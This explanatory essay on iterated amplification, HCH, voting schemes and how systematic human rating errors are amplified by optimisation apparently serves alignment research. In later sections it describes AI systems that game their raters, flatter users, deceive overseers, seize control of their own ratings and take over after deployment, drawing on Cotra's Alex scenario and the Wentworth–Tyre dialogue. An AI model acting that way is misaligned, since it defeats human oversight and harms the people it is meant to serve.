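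Meyerson and colleagues achieved some of that independence by discarding any response that was longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This cut the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step took 18 votes, because the model kept proposing to move disk 13 onto disk 14 despite the smaller disks on top. They also tried a version closer to HCH, in which models voted on how to split a multiplication problem as well as on the answers. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

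The same kind of voting failed on a different puzzle in fewer than 200 steps. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces have to swap places, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves with $n$ pieces on each side. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again gave the strategy in advance and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12, and never with 13. Most steps were easy, but on a few of them the model was wrong more than half the time. Typically it miscounted a long row of identical pieces and left one out. More votes didn't help, because they converged on the same wrong answer.

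Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model work out eight moves from both the current position and the previous one whenever the votes on a step disagreed, and then choose the next move that these longer attempts supported. The success rate with 13 pieces rose from zero to 76%. However, the models could also agree on a wrong move, and on some larger puzzles this happened so often that the researchers had to start with 70 votes per step. The hard steps differed considerably between models, so a mixed group of models might have got past some of them.

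The two puzzles make it hard to judge a tree by its average rater. A developer would have to know whether most raters fail on some questions, because a few such questions can matter more than hundreds of easy ones.

### Reliability amplification

Counting matching answers works for Towers of Hanoi, where all correct answers are identical, but not for a question like "Should I have the surgery?", where two good answers may not share a single sentence. Christiano took up this problem in 2016 under the name reliability amplification, which means using an agent that usually behaves well to build one that behaves well much more often, without losing too much ability.

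He modelled an unreliable agent as a random draw. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent behaves acceptably on every input, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it is an adversary. This is a pessimistic model of a tired contractor, but anything that works against an adversary should also work against carelessness. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a group of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including an adversary. Even if $\varepsilon$ starts very small, repeated rounds of amplification could push the chance of failure towards certainty.

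Christiano's procedure draws three agents from this lottery. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves any number of the three proposals, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

If at least two of the three agents are adversaries, the group fails, but this happens with probability of only about $3\varepsilon^2$. A single adversary is more likely, with probability of about $3\varepsilon$. If the group then chose at random, it would pick the adversary's proposal a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to $\varepsilon$, the same as for one agent. Any gain must come from the two good agents recognising good proposals. If they always do, only the $3\varepsilon^2$ remains, and an error rate of 1% drops to 0.03%. Christiano treated this as the best case and thought that imperfect recognition would more likely reduce the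 error by some constant factor.

Agents may fail to recognize a bad answer even when nearly every answer is good. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If agents can't tell that good answers different from their own are also good, they can't single out the bad one. The error rate then stays at 1%, however many agents take part.

A series of decisions is harder, because a good first step may depend on a plan that only one agent knows. Once the group takes that step, it relies on that agent for the next one. If the agent then fails, the others can't carry on. Christiano answered that the agents would need to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

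The agents also need to be about equally able. An adversary much cleverer than its colleagues could swing the vote between their two proposals towards the one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Since a group of three is about three times as likely as a single agent to include an adversary, the procedure could then make things worse. Even a group of good agents has less time for the question, because its members spend some of it arguing.

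So voting buys reliability at some cost in ability, while amplification does the opposite. Say that a round of amplification adds $\Delta'$ to ability and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, and that a round of voting costs $\Delta$ in ability and divides the failure rate by $R$. Undoing the damage from one round of amplification takes $\log R'/\log R$ rounds of voting. The system therefore gets more capable without getting less reliable only if

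$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

If amplification makes failure ten times as likely and voting only halves it, each round of amplification has to add more than 3.3 times as much capability as a round of voting loses. Nobody had measured these quantities. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition. If none did, he thought cascading failures could be fatal to the whole idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones. In the best case, voting reduces a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ to the order of $\varepsilon^2$, and the condition holds once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Even then, the reliability of the human and of the training method limits how low the failure rate can go.

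### Questions on which H nearly always fails

The lottery assumes that an agent's failures don't depend on the question. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that the procedure amplifies failure on any question the agent is very likely to get wrong. For example, if H gets a question wrong 95% of the time, a majority vote of three gets it wrong more than 99% of the time. Christiano accepted that these cases need a separate remedy, which he called security amplification.

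The aim there is to make bad inputs harder to find. Christiano preferred this to counting how common they are, because someone searching for an input may find it even if it almost never comes up by chance. His example was an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about the weakness, so nobody can warn the agent, and every copy has it.

Christiano hoped to avoid such weaknesses by never showing the whole input to any one copy of H. In his meta-execution scheme, one copy might handle "a sentence with this list of words", where each word is only a pointer to another copy that has seen that word and can answer questions about it. Together, the copies could then work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. They could also vary their wording at random, so that an attacker couldn't easily make them produce the phrase themselves.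 The low-bandwidth overseer is based on the same reasoning.

How much this helps with ordinary errors of judgement is less clear. Christiano considered questions that a person can answer by intuition in twenty seconds but can't explain or break down. Bottom-level raters answer questions of this kind. If the intuition is predictably wrong, splitting the larger question more finely leads to the same intuition. People higher in the tree could try to reach their conclusion another way, but they would need a reason to distrust the first.

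In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed possible obstacles, including errors that amplification amplifies. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument against meta-execution. He argued that any such system useful enough to answer general questions could probably be made to run any computation, since computer systems very easily acquire this ability by accident. An attacker might then find an input that makes the whole tree run the attacker's program without any one person in it seeing anything suspicious. Saunders added that keeping each person's view small could make such an attack harder to notice, so the system as a whole might lose the security that each node gains.

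Christiano later wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. The two puzzles also suggest a practical difficulty. Pushkin and Abbé got past their hard steps by showing the model more of the problem, whereas meta-execution protects H by showing each copy less of it.

### When each model helps to judge the next

Errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, a form of iterated amplification in which people judge results instead of demonstrating answers. A user first trains an agent $A_1$ with ordinary feedback. $A_1$ then helps the user judge the work of $A_2$, which helps judge $A_3$, and so on. To train an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, the user would rely on earlier agents to summarise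 the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether the process can dampen them. Suppose, in a toy model, that each level adds a new error of 1% and also inherits some multiple of the error below it. If it inherits half, the total stays below 2% however many levels there are. If it inherits 1.2 times the error below, the total reaches about 26% after ten levels and keeps growing.

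One suggestion is to dampen errors with groups of agents, or with agents trained to look for mistakes. Groups should help with random slips for the same reasons that voting does. Omissions are harder to fix. If the user forgets to ask about some aspect of a novel, such as whether it copies another book, the next agent may do anything with that aspect. The proposed remedy is to have one agent suggest how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the first has missed. This helps only if the second agent notices things that the first agent and the user don't.

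Leike and colleagues think that if the errors stay within bounds, one could argue by a kind of induction that the whole series is safe: the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps produce another. But the first agent learns from the user's unaided judgement, including any mistake the user makes consistently.

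## Why predictable errors in ratings do more harm than random ones

If a reader always overlooks the same weakness in novels, an AI trained to win that reader's approval can learn to benefit from the oversight every time, while an ordinary writer will benefit only now and then. Some alignment researchers conclude that predictable mistakes in human ratings could make a powerful AI dangerous even if everything else about its training worked perfectly.

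Their argument is a version of what programmers call "garbage in, garbage out":

1. The AI does exactly what earns the highest ratings. Inner alignment has succeeded, distillation has lost nothing, and training has found the best-scoring behaviour.
2. Ratings differ from what people want in regular ways.
3. A strong enough search for high ratings finds the cases where the ratings are much too high.
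4. So the AI does things that people rate highly but wouldn't want.

Iterated amplification sends its answers to a stronger judge than a lone rater, but that judge still consists of the same people answering smaller questions. It removes an error only if they don't all make it, or if splitting the question exposes it.

The third premise applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once somebody aims for it. Eli Tyre gives an everyday example in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. At twenty, Tyre decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards lighter books.

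### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise for ratings is best-of-N sampling. A model writes $N$ answers to the same question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating.

Suppose a model's answers about eye surgery are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and a rater scores 99% of them exactly right. The other 1% are worthless but so polished that the rater gives them full marks. The chance that at least one of these is among $N$ candidates, and therefore gets the top rating, is $1-0.99^N$.

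| Candidates | Chance that a worthless answer wins | Winner's average rating | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 99.6 | 36.2 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 100.0 | 0.0 |

*What a developer gets by keeping the top-rated answer, if the rater is right about 99% of answers.*

The search does more good than harm up to about ten candidates. Beyond that, quality falls while the ratings keep rising, so a developer who sees only the ratings has no reason to stop. The failure rate depends roughly on the number of candidates multiplied by the share of polished wrong answers. If the developer removed 90% of those answers, searching through ten times as many candidates would bring the failure rate back to 63%.

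Random mistakes are much easier to deal with, because voting removes most of them. If different raters gave their undeserved top marks to different candidates, requiring two of three raters to agree would lower the chance of at least one such mark among 100 candidates from 63% to about 3%.

If quality and rating error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, the top-rated of 100 answers is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical answer, and the top-rated of 1,000 is 2.3 better. The ratings exaggerate how good the top-rated answer is, but choosing from more answers still gives a better one on average. Smaller random errors do even less damage.

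Commenters on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argued about how far this reassuring case extends. One had proved with a colleague that harder selection can improve the true value without limit, for instance when the error is independent of the true value and extremes of both are rare enough. Another replied that this result treats a rating as the true value plus an error, whereas a badly wrong rating may have almost nothing to do with the true value. The first commenter agreed that independence was "an extremely strong assumption".

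*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Wrong answers can eventually get the top score, even if they score worse on average, if their scores vary enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall as in the table, or fall and then rise.

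An exact formula shows why a rater's average accuracy says so little about the outcome. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that best-of-N changes the share of answers with some flaw by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\;U^{N-1}\right).$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a flawed answer and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is the share of candidates that score no higher than that answer. With 100 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight $U^{99}$ of about 0.37, and one at the 90th percentile gets 0.00003. The chance of selecting a flawed answer therefore depends almost entirely on how good the ratings are among the highest-scoring answers.

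Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-N made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. So optimisation can also help, because it strengthens whatever the ratings get right.

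Stronger selection doesn't always lead to cheating. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model repeatedly chose whichever of an agent's possible next actions seemed to make the most progress. The researchers worried that this would favour shortcuts such as editing the tests, but they flagged only 17 cases, and no setting differed significantly from the baseline without selection. However, a program could check whether those tasks had succeeded, and no such program exists for advice about surgery.

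### What more ratings can't reveal

Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the ratings themselves don't show which ones are mistaken. An essay on an AI forum explains why, using a well-known anchoring experiment. American students first said whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then said what they would pay, and the irrelevant digits strongly affected their answers.

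The essay simplifies this to a person who values a keyboard at $25, give or take some random variation. After hearing a number $s$, the person offers three quarters of $25 plus a quarter of $s$. Someone who has heard 90 offers about $41, and someone who has heard 10 offers about $21. Over many people, the offers average about $31, so with enough data an AI could rule out the theory that people value the keyboard at $25 and make only random errors.

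Two theories remain. Either people value the keyboard at $25 and have an anchoring bias, or they have no bias and really value it more after hearing a high number. Both theories predict the same offers and are about equally simple, so no amount of further data will decide between them. A person knows that someone's social security number has no bearing on what a keyboard is worth, but that is knowledge about human values, which is what developers hoped to get from the ratings. The essay's author thought there were ways around the problem, though no easy ones.

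Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The best prediction of what people will answer includes their mistakes, so an AI that learns faithfully from human feedback learns the mistakes too. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what raters reward would kill the raters. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the errors are in the ratings.

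Yudkowsky doesn't expect an AI to pursue ratings perfectly. In item 16 of the same list, he argues that training on an exact target doesn't produce an AI that pursues that target in new situations. In item 18, he adds that an AI can also get high ratings by deceiving the raters or replacing them. Item 20 is narrower than either of these, and a reader can easily accept that people make predictable mistakes and still wonder why an AI that learned them would kill anyone.

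### How wrong a rating can safely be

Tyre asked Wentworth why ratings that are slightly off in a predictable direction should lead to catastrophe, rather than just to some loss in the places where the ratings are wrong.

Wentworth answered that "bias" was a misleading word because it implies that ratings are roughly right. He thought that in many situations human ratings are spectacularly far from what people want. He said that an approximation is safe to optimise as long as it is accurate everywhere.

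A short calculation shows what accuracy everywhere would guarantee. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of an outcome and $a(x)$ its rating, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $C$. If $\hat{x}$ is the outcome with the best rating and $x^*$ is the one that is really best, then

$$f(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; a(\hat{x})-C \;\ge\; a(x^*)-C \;\ge\; f(x^*)-2C.$$

If no rating is off by more than $C$ points, people lose at most $2C$ points, however hard the AI searches. The rater of the surgery answers is exactly right 99 times out of 100 but wrong by the full 100 points on the remaining answer. So $C$ is 100, and the guarantee is useless because it allows a loss of 200 points on a 100-point scale.

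Ratings do not strictly have to be accurate everywhere. Wentworth conceded that larger errors can be harmless where the rating and the true value are both very low, since an AI optimizing for high ratings will usually avoid those outcomes. Errors are most dangerous when they give a terrible outcome a high rating. Tyre mostly agreed, but added that a powerful AI will create situations nobody foresaw, so in practice the ratings would have to generalize correctly to almost any situation.

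Wentworth used a day at a theme park to argue that ratings are a poor guide even in ordinary life. Waiting in line takes up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of what he remembers afterwards. A park that aimed only for good reviews would build more roller coasters and do little about the queues. He acknowledged that mild optimisation of this sort does not lead to extinction, and suggested that it instead produces something like the modern economy, in which most people are visibly well off but often not very happy.

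Tyre then proposed giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, including picnics, camping trips and rainy days with a book. His own idea of happiness was vague, so the AI only had to get every important dimension right, not match his idea exactly. Tyre thought it would be fine if the AI decided that people should live as computer simulations. It would be horrifying if the simulations acted happy but felt nothing, but with enough examples the AI might learn that this matters.

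### When the AI learns what raters do

Wentworth replied that an AI can understand happiness without pursuing it. He expected an AI to form a reasonably human idea of happiness and also to learn what leads raters to press the button. Whenever the two differ in training, the AI gets more reward for doing what leads raters to press the button. He therefore expected it to end up pursuing its idea of the rating process.

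What the AI does next depends on what that idea is. If it is a person judging the world from a few snapshots, the AI might perfect whatever the cameras can see and do anything at all with the rest of the world. If it refers to the actual raters in their building, the AI might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the rating software and fill the database with approvals.

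Tyre objected that raters would heavily penalise anything of the kind during training. Wentworth imagined training in which the AI could do this to simulated people. The AI works out that the real raters, who are watching, would disapprove, so it leaves the simulated people alone. Once it can reach the real raters, the same reasoning leads it to put them in the suits. The AI only needs to understand accurately how its ratings are produced to do this, without a long-term plan or any intention to deceive.

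Tyre still had doubts about the order in which an AI learns things. "Don't hurt people" is a simple lesson, and an AI might internalise it long before it understood the rating process in detail. Safety would then depend on the AI generalising that lesson by a moderate amount. If an AI has learned not to stab or shoot people but doesn't generalise to respecting their bodies, it will find some way of hurting them that nobody penalised. But if it generalises all the way to "do whatever the raters reward", the earlier lesson no longer protects anyone.

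Wentworth thought more general intelligence relies more on modelling the world and searching for plans, and less on instincts of this kind. How much instinct remains would depend on how AI develops. Tyre wasn't sure, because GPT-4 seemed fairly general, yet he guessed it was closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. He eventually judged the argument a good guess about superintelligence, but expected the real thing to be strange in ways nobody had predicted. That seems fair, since the argument shows how wrong ratings could lead to disaster but relies on a picture of the AI's mind that neither of them could confirm.

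### A company that takes only the obvious precautions

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra tells a similar story but describes the developer in more detail. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, mainly with human feedback. Cotra assumes a "naive safety effort", in which Magma works hard to make Alex behave well from day to day but takes only basic measures against the possibility that AI will seize power. She didn't think companies would necessarily behave this way, but she wanted to know what would happen if they did.

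By the end of training, Alex can do scientific research, so it understands how its own training works and what its raters are like. Cotra compares it to an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marking. Whenever the raters believe something false, Alex gets more reward by agreeing with them. In her example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have got more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Alex can also get more reward through actions whose harms people tend to underrate, such as rare disasters and damage spread thinly over a large population.

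Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the raters and ignoring what they intended whenever that earns more reward. Some of Magma's obvious remedies would improve the ratings, but she argues that Alex would still do best by playing the training game. It would exploit the mistakes that thoughtful people make if Magma hired more thoughtful raters, and work out when it might be in a trap if Magma set traps and punished bad behaviour. Honesty can at best earn as much reward as the training game, and only if Alex never meets a situation in training where it could see that dishonesty would earn more.

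While Alex remains in the laboratory, this may not matter much. Cotra points out that students, consultants and politicians routinely manipulate the people who judge them, and most people don't consider that an imminent danger. The danger comes after Magma deploys huge numbers of copies, which advance technology so fast that people can no longer follow what the copies are doing. At that point, the surest way for Alex to get high ratings is to take control of the ratings. In this story, the raters' errors contribute to the takeover indirectly, by teaching Alex, while it is still harmless, to treat its raters' approval as something to obtain by any means that work.

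### Noise, good habits and repairs

The best-known experimental reply concerns the second premise. In an imagined dialogue on an AI forum, an optimist points out that neural networks learn well from data full of wrong labels, and asks why biased ratings should lead to death when they might just make an AI perform slightly worse. The evidence comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), in which a network learned to recognise over 90% of handwritten digits from data with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one.

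Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, so that images of one digit were especially likely to be labeled as a particular other digit. With 20 noisy labels for every clean one, this made little difference to accuracy until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. One reader of the dialogue thought this counted against Yudkowsky, because a frequent and easily described mistake had done hardly any harm. Another disagreed, noting that accuracy fell to around 50% when the two labels were equally common, and expected it to fall to nearly zero once the wrong label was more common.

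The second reader has the stronger argument. A network that picks the most likely label will be right as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one, even if the wrong labels together far outnumber it. The experiments therefore support the distinction between random and systematic error. Rolnick and colleagues never tested a case where labellers choose one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. They also let errors depend on which digit was in a picture but not on the picture itself, so no 7 was more likely to be mislabelled because of how it was written. And they tested the networks on ordinary pictures, while an AI that optimises for ratings searches for whatever the raters misjudge.

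The mathematical results have similar limits. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with $K$ possible labels and unlimited data, certain networks can reach the best achievable accuracy if fewer than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels are noise. For a task with ten digits, almost 90% of the labels can be noise. The proof requires every wrong label to be equally likely, and the paper offers only a conjecture for other kinds of noise.

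Errors in human comparisons of answers seem to follow patterns. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that the error rate can differ substantially from one comparison to the next, since people seldom miss an obvious failure to follow instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some common systematic mistakes, including a preference for longer answers and for fluent answers that are wrong. Even errors caused by tiredness may not be random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if working conditions keep pushing raters' judgement the same way, averaging won't remove the effect, even when the raters work independently. They propose this as a hypothesis to test and haven't measured it.

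Another reply is that training may instil much good behaviour despite the errors. The optimist in the forum dialogue points out that language models get most of their abilities from predicting human text. Developers then adjust them with RLHF, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. RLHF makes the model repeat the kind of behaviour that earned rewards, which is different from giving it a plan to get as much reward as possible. If raters mostly reward honest help, the model may become honest and helpful. The pessimist answers that human text contains plenty of flattery and trickery, so a model can exploit its raters without straying far from the original.

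A second formula from Shapira and colleagues supports a bit of both. If a share $p$ of the original model's answers has some flaw, RLHF in its idealised form changes that share by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ for flawed and sound answers, $Z$ is the average for all answers, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how strongly the developer optimises. If the original model almost never makes the mistake, $p$ is tiny and there is little to amplify, which supports the optimistic view. But whether the flaw spreads depends on which answers earn more reward, and the penalty doesn't change that. As $\beta$ grows, a few flawed answers with extremely high rewards can also outweigh all the other answers, even if sound answers earn more on average.

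The optimist is denying the first premise, because a model with good habits doesn't do exactly what earns the highest ratings. Such habits make disaster less likely, but counting on them means relying on training to be imperfect in a convenient way. Cotra thought this was a dangerous bet, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce an AI that transforms the world, yet too weak to teach it that dishonesty earns higher ratings.

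Developers can correct some predictable errors as they appear. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate which judgements were likely to reflect a cognitive bias, and adjusted how much the training relied on them. This produced a more rational model even from strongly biased ratings. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

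All of this works best on errors that somebody knows about. In the forum dialogue, the optimist is encouraged that researchers can study each generation of models and fix what they find before the next one arrives. The pessimist replies that many rating errors would never show up as failures. Raters and developers may share a false belief, or nobody may have time to check the citations in an answer. A recommendation may also work well for years before it does serious harm, as leaded petrol did. Developers have caught training runs rewarding raters' errors, which gives the optimist some grounds for confidence, but those are only the errors that somebody noticed.

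### What an amplified judge could catch

Amplification is a more ambitious repair, since it aims to produce better judgements in the first place. Cotra deliberately left advanced versions of it out of her scenario. In 2022 she thought there was no strong evidence yet that such methods could keep up with a model's abilities, and that if they could, the remaining risks would be different. Her argument is therefore about naive feedback and applies to amplification only to the extent that the amplified judge makes the same mistakes as a single rater.

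A tree of raters can sometimes catch an error that every one of them would miss alone. Suppose a polished answer recommends eye surgery but misquotes the complication rate from a clinical trial. Every rater who reads the whole answer admires it. But if H asks "What rate does the trial report?", a bottom-level rater only has to find a number, and the polished writing doesn't affect that task.

Now suppose that everyone in the tree finds one vivid story about lost sight more convincing than a table of results from thousands of patients. The people reading the posts give such stories too much prominence, and H gives them too much weight when combining the answers. Splitting the question hasn't exposed anything, because the bias affects the small questions as much as the large one. The final answer now looks better supported, since several people seem to have reached the same view separately.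 (Wentworth also has a separate case against decomposition.)

If splitting questions exposed nine out of ten polished wrong answers, the best of 100 candidates would be wrong about 10% of the time instead of 63%. But the method is meant to produce more capable models, which can search more widely, and searching ten times as many candidates would bring the error rate back to about 63%. Each round therefore has to expose errors faster than the new model gets better at finding the remaining ones.

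Wentworth agreed with Tyre that the problem would mostly go away if raters knew everything, although an AI might still learn to want ratings that indicate happy people rather than happy people themselves. Tyre then suggested a weaker condition, that the AI should know nothing its raters don't know. Wentworth answered "maybe", because training might still favour an AI that never thinks about the effects of its plans that people would dislike. Raters who knew everything the AI was thinking would then find nothing to object to. Amplification aims at something close to Tyre's condition, because H judges each new model with the help of copies of the last one.

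## What critics of HCH claim and how its defenders reply

H can judge a new model with the help of older ones only if the judging divides into parts that each copy can handle. Critics of HCH doubt that it does, and they often make three complaints without separating them: that the people in the tree aren't good enough, that hard problems don't split into small pieces, and that a large tree favours persuasive messages over true ones even when everyone in it is able and means well. Better raters would answer the first complaint almost by definition. They would do much less for a problem that won't split, because even careful workers can't use information they never receive. They might help a good deal against persuasive messages, but only if they were hard to persuade, which a test of accuracy on small questions doesn't measure.

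In a 2022 forum post and the discussion below it, John Wentworth argued that problems don't split and that trees favour persuasion. He labelled the post an uncharitable rant and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder. When a reader complained that a one-sided rant leaves other people to correct it, Wentworth accepted the criticism but said he would never have got round to writing the post otherwise.

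### The infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" because everyone in it hands parts of a problem to underlings. Defenders tend to reply that real bureaucracies fail because of office politics, whereas everyone in HCH is trying to help. Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are decent people already trying to help. In another discussion he pointed to government intelligence agencies, which, like HCH, exist to inform a decision-maker at the top. In his experience, such organisations work no better than others.

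He blames a shortage of coordination instead. His *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* (2020) describes failures in which nobody had a motive to fail. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones when customers call. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the marines held one side of the island and the army the other, and their radios were incompatible. An army officer who needed the marines had to find a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg, in North Carolina. Wentworth also infers from pay that the skill of coordinating people is scarce. Managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers mostly coordinate other people, and those who coordinate more people tend to earn more. This evidence is suggestive at best, since some of these people also take large risks or have access to money and contacts that others lack.

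The same thing could easily happen in the tree that advises on eye surgery. One copy of H works out how much the operation would save over ten years. Another copy, in a different branch, reads that some patients need glasses again after seven years. The first copy needed to know that, but neither copy has any reason to consider the other's work. Both have answered their own question correctly, so replacing them with more accurate people would not fix this. Somebody above them has to notice that one answer affects the other.

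Wentworth calls what is missing an interface, a way of dividing work so that the people on each side need to know little about the other side. He thinks people are bad at finding new interfaces, and *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* gives the boundaries between a company's departments as one example of the shortage. Production lines and competitive markets show that good interfaces exist. But anyone who could reliably find them for new problems could make a great deal of money, and he takes the fact that nobody has done so as evidence that finding them is hard.

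Cotra had proposed "sandwiching" experiments, in which people without expertise try to get expert-level results from a model that knows more than they do. Wentworth claimed that ordinary business already shows how such experiments would go. In his best-known example, a business owner who has a rough idea of what a contract should do but knows no law works with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects the two to write a much worse contract than one owner who is also an expert on contracts. He said he had seen the same thing with product designers, who did far better work when they could also write the code than when they had to explain themselves to an engineer. People have had this problem for centuries and have strong financial reasons to solve it, yet he sees no good general solution.

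These are one person's observations, and he measured nothing, but his example shows clearly where the difficulty lies. Even with an honest lawyer and an attentive owner, the contract may omit something because the owner didn't know it was worth mentioning and the lawyer didn't know to ask.

In an earlier discussion of the same example, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. That is impractical in real life, but amplification might provide something equivalent, such as an enormous team of copies of the owner. Wentworth asked why anyone thought HCH resembles a person thinking for a long time, since nobody in the tree does that. Cotra replied with the example of someone choosing a house. Given enough time, the buyer would check every neighbourhood in every city for safety, price,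 walkability and so on. A buyer with an army of clones could assign one to each feature of each neighbourhood, have others combine the reports into a view of each place, and run a knockout tournament between the places.

Wentworth wrote that HCH is "basically assuming that problems factor." Christiano confirmed that he had in mind a large chain of people who each think for a short time, and said that nobody knew whether it would work. Choosing a house is easy to split into parts because the safety of one neighbourhood has nothing to do with the price of another, but the clauses of a contract are rarely so independent.

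### How many problems have to split

One reply is that companies routinely divide up their work and accomplish things that no individual could. One commenter pointed out that among start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the price a company eventually fetches rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth disputed this evidence, partly because success leads companies to hire more people, and partly because Instagram had, as he recalled, 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He also thought it missed the point, because a hundred people working for a month have a hundred times as many hours as one person, but for HCH to work, they would have to succeed without any of them doing a large share of the thinking.

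He also didn't deny that some problems can be split. He asked whether aligning AI involves even one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial. This standard is strict, because if 99% of subproblems split well and a project contains a hundred of them, independently chosen, the chance that all of them split well is only about 37%. It may be too strict, since a subproblem that can't be split does no harm if one person can solve it in the time allowed, and H may also find a way to avoid it. Giving each copy a day instead of fifteen minutes would therefore make some projects feasible, but not one that requires a single person to learn for several years.

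An engineer who commented on the post gave the most concrete account of why work is hard to split up. Ten people can design a more complex device than any one of them could, he wrote, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. They need that overlap because "all abstractions are leaky", meaning that the simple description of a part, which is supposed to let others use it without knowing how it works inside, always leaves out something that matters. If a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time, he expected the project to collapse because nobody would understand the task well enough to do it.

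In his last job he had often sketched the algorithms, read the laser and chip specifications, and worked out what the users needed, all on the same project. He wasn't the best person for any of these tasks. But sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once somebody realises that the users never needed what the specification required. Even a brilliant specialist who sees only the laser won't think of changing the algorithm.

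Defenders can answer that HCH doesn't have to be efficient. In a long exchange with Wentworth, one commenter proposed that H could pass a difficult question on whole, rather than splitting it, to something like a scientific community inside the tree. There, rival teams would try different approaches, other teams would criticise them, and copies would use pointers to ask about anything ambiguous. The community could devote more than 99% of its effort to catching mistakes, which no real bureaucracy could sustain. The commenter also assumed H would be a team of hand-picked people with good tools.

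Wentworth thought this was limited by ability as well as resources. If H can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud, H probably can't tell who could, so asking more copies doesn't help. Passing on the question unaltered isn't safe either, because its wording is already an imperfect version of what the asker wants. In software, he noted, a boss can explain the whole problem in reasonable detail and still get a solution to a different one. He also disliked answering every objection by saying that the humans can deal with it, because this implies a long unwritten list of things the humans have to do. Running HCH won't reveal what is missing from that list, because nobody notices when the humans in the tree fail to ask a question.

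The commenter agreed about the list, and said this was why the tree contained people. Anyone who could write down everything required of H probably wouldn't need H. He was "pretty confident" that a good enough team would find most of what it needed, and doubted that honest people could promise more. He was much less sure about iterated amplification, which has to be trained and can't use such elaborate checking. That admission is important because nobody will ever run HCH itself, so a defence that works only for HCH leaves the practical method undefended.

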